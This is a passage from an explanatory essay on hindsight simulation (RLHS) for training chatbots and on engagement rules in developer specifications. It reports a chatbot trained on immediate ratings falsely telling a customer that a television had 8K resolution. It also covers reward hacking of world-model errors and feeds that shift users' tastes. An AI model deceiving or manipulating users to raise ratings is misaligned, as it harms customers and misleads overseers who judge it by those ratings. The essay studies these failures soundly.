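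In *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* (RLHS), the world model therefore simulates the outcome of the customer's decision before anyone rates the chatbot. Liang and colleagues argue that this works even with an inaccurate world model, because the chatbot can't influence the model's predictions and so isn't rewarded for trying to distort them. But the chatbot could still learn to exploit consistent errors in the world model. If the world model always predicts that one brand of television is reliable, training will reward the chatbot for recommending that brand even if it is unreliable.

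### A chatbot that sells televisions

In the main experiment, a simulated customer had to choose among three products or buy nothing. The customer needed one particular feature, and in some versions also wanted a low price. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Liang and colleagues scored the result as follows:

- buying nothing scored 0
- buying a product without the required feature scored −1
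- buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option, divided by the price paid.

In one example, a customer who requires 8K resolution is choosing among three televisions. Two have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 1,438 / 1,860, or about 0.77. The third costs $1,010, and its listing does not specify a resolution. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the third television had 8K resolution and recommended it. One trained with simulated hindsight recommended the $1,438 model.

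The chatbots were small language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). A larger model, with 70 billion, played the customer, rated the service and simulated the outcomes. Training used 10,000 comparisons per task.

During training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose and true utility (the score above) fell below zero. One chatbot ended with an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1 (about 4.9 out of 5) and a true utility of −0.71. Since no outcome scores below −1 and only unsuitable purchases score below 0, at least 71 percent of its customers must have bought something that lacked the feature they needed.

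With simulated hindsight, the same model reached a true utility of 0.18. Satisfaction fell to 0.41, or about 3.8 out of 5, so a company that looked only at ratings would have thought the chatbot had got much worse. True utility was still 0.12 when the small model simulated the outcomes itself, so the improvement didn't depend on having a much better model to simulate them. Chatbots that recommended restaurants and online courses showed the same pattern.

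The harm was greater when training gave the chatbot more freedom to optimize the reward. A chatbot trained on a fixed set of comparisons ended with a true utility of −0.51. The one that fell to −0.71 kept producing new answers for a reward model to score, so it could move further from the answers in those comparisons. This fits Goodhart's law, though the two training methods also differ in other ways.

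### Two hundred shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested two of the trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. Each person received a shopping task, asked a chatbot for information and decided what to buy. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met their requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and their choices determined the regret rate.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with simulated hindsight |
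|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings differ by only 0.05 points. With about 100 people in each group, the standard error of that difference is about 0.14 points, so a company could not have told from these ratings which chatbot was better. When people also knew whether the product met the requirement, the ratings differed by more than a point.

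The people in this study did not want a television, spend their own money or live with what they bought. The chatbots' answers were also written in advance, so nobody could ask for more details. A real customer who had lost $1,000 might have been angrier or checked the listing first.

Simulated raters supplied most of the ratings used in training. In a separate test, their choice between two shops matched that of most human participants in all ten scenarios. If the true rate of agreement were only 74 percent, they would still match in all ten about 5 percent of the time, so the test does not rule out frequent disagreement.

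Hindsight can also be incomplete. In one simulated case, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but a chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. The customer bought it, for a score of 770 / 950, or 0.81. Afterward, the customer learned only whether that dishwasher had the right racks, and so had no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tested a version that reveals the features of every option, but outside a simulation people rarely learn that much.

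### From televisions to video feeds

The constructed user's evening has no feature that, like 8K resolution, settles whether the user got what they wanted. A simulation might predict that the user will sleep for six hours instead of seven, but someone would still have to decide how much an hour of sleep is worth compared with an hour of videos. Asking a simulated user whether they regret the evening doesn't solve this problem, because language models learn from text in which people often disapprove of screen time. The simulated regret may reflect that norm rather than this user's values.

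The simulation also has to run long enough. Suppose each day's outcomes count for a fraction *γ* as much as the previous day's. The paper's mathematics implies that stopping the simulation after *N* days can distort a comparison between two systems by at most *γ*^(*N*+1) of the largest possible difference. After 50 days, the possible error is 0.5 percent if *γ* = 0.9, but 60 percent if *γ* = 0.99. Most consequences of a shopping decision may appear within a week, but the effects of an AI companion can take much longer. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, much of the early appeal of warm versions took several weeks to wear off.

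### When the system changes the judge

Hindsight simulation assumes that a chatbot can change what people believe but not what they value. Someone who learns that their television lacks 8K resolution will be disappointed because they still want 8K. If the chatbot had persuaded them to stop caring about resolution, they could learn every fact about the television and remain satisfied.

Suppose a feed can show the constructed user mostly science clips or mostly gossip, and that a month of gossip would change the user's tastes:

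| | Rating by the user's present tastes | Rating by the tastes the feed would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Science clips | 7 | 7 |
| Gossip clips | 4 | 9 |

A system trained to raise next month's ratings would choose gossip. It wouldn't need to deceive anyone, and the user's future ratings would be sincere. This is a mild version of the billionaire's pill in Heathwood's example, except that nobody asks the user's permission.

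In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) show that training methods which assume fixed preferences can reward a system for changing people's preferences in ways those people may not want. They also compare eight ways of defining a good outcome when preferences can change, and find that each either allows some undesirable influence or is too cautious.

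In the gossip example, judging by present tastes rules out the gossip, but it also rules out anything a person has to learn to enjoy. If the user would rate jazz at 3 today and 9 after a month, a system that goes by present tastes will never play it. Judging by future tastes allows jazz but also rewards any change that makes the user easier to please. Requiring approval from both the present and the future user rules out the gossip and jazz.

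Another proposal is to train the system only on immediate effects, so that it isn't rewarded for changing people's tastes over time. This removes the incentive for slow manipulation, but it also removes the reward for slow benefits, such as teaching someone a language. It brings back the weaknesses of quick ratings, and the system may still change people's tastes by accident.

A developer could instead compare the user's tastes with those they would have developed without the system. The developer could estimate this by withholding the personalised feed from a random group of similar users for several months. If users with the feed come to love gossip and the others don't, the feed probably caused the change. The comparison can't show whether the change was bad, since it would also detect a feed that taught people to like jazz. To judge that, the developer could describe the change to people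 who haven't yet been through it and ask whether they would accept it. This is close to Railton's test, and it would let people agree to learn about jazz while declining the gossip. But they might refuse some changes they would later have been glad of.

### Rules about engagement

AI companies also write down how they want their models to treat users, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a commitment to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". The word "non-beneficial" leaves room for long conversations that help people, but someone has to decide which time counts as beneficial.

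OpenAI relies mainly on what users ask for, interpreted in context. In the October 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) wanted its models to push back politely when a request went against the user's apparent interests, then respect the user's final decision. A user's later instructions generally replaced earlier ones. The same version added a rule, which users could not switch off, against encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on the AI.

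The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists faithfulness to human intent first among its five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the new text covers how past conversations and stored memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. Under the new text, models should also strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new versions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

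Anthropic gives more weight to what people would endorse on reflection. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, the company wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because it improves their lives, not out of compulsion. Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills.

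Neither company treats use as proof of value. Their approaches could differ if the hypothetical user asks an assistant on Sunday to help them stop chatting by midnight, then asks to continue at 12:30 a.m. on Tuesday. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, Tuesday's request would probably replace Sunday's, though the assistant could mention the plan first. Anthropic's test gives Sunday's plan more weight if the user would still endorse it. But Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, so in practice both assistants might remind the user once and then continue the chat.

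Written rules don't determine what training rewards. OpenAI's Spec discouraged sycophancy when the company released the GPT-4o update, and *SpecEval* (2025) cites that update as an example of the gap between developers' specifications and their models' behaviour. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models, according to *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. If developers trained a model directly on that test, they would need a different test to find out whether its users had become less dependent.
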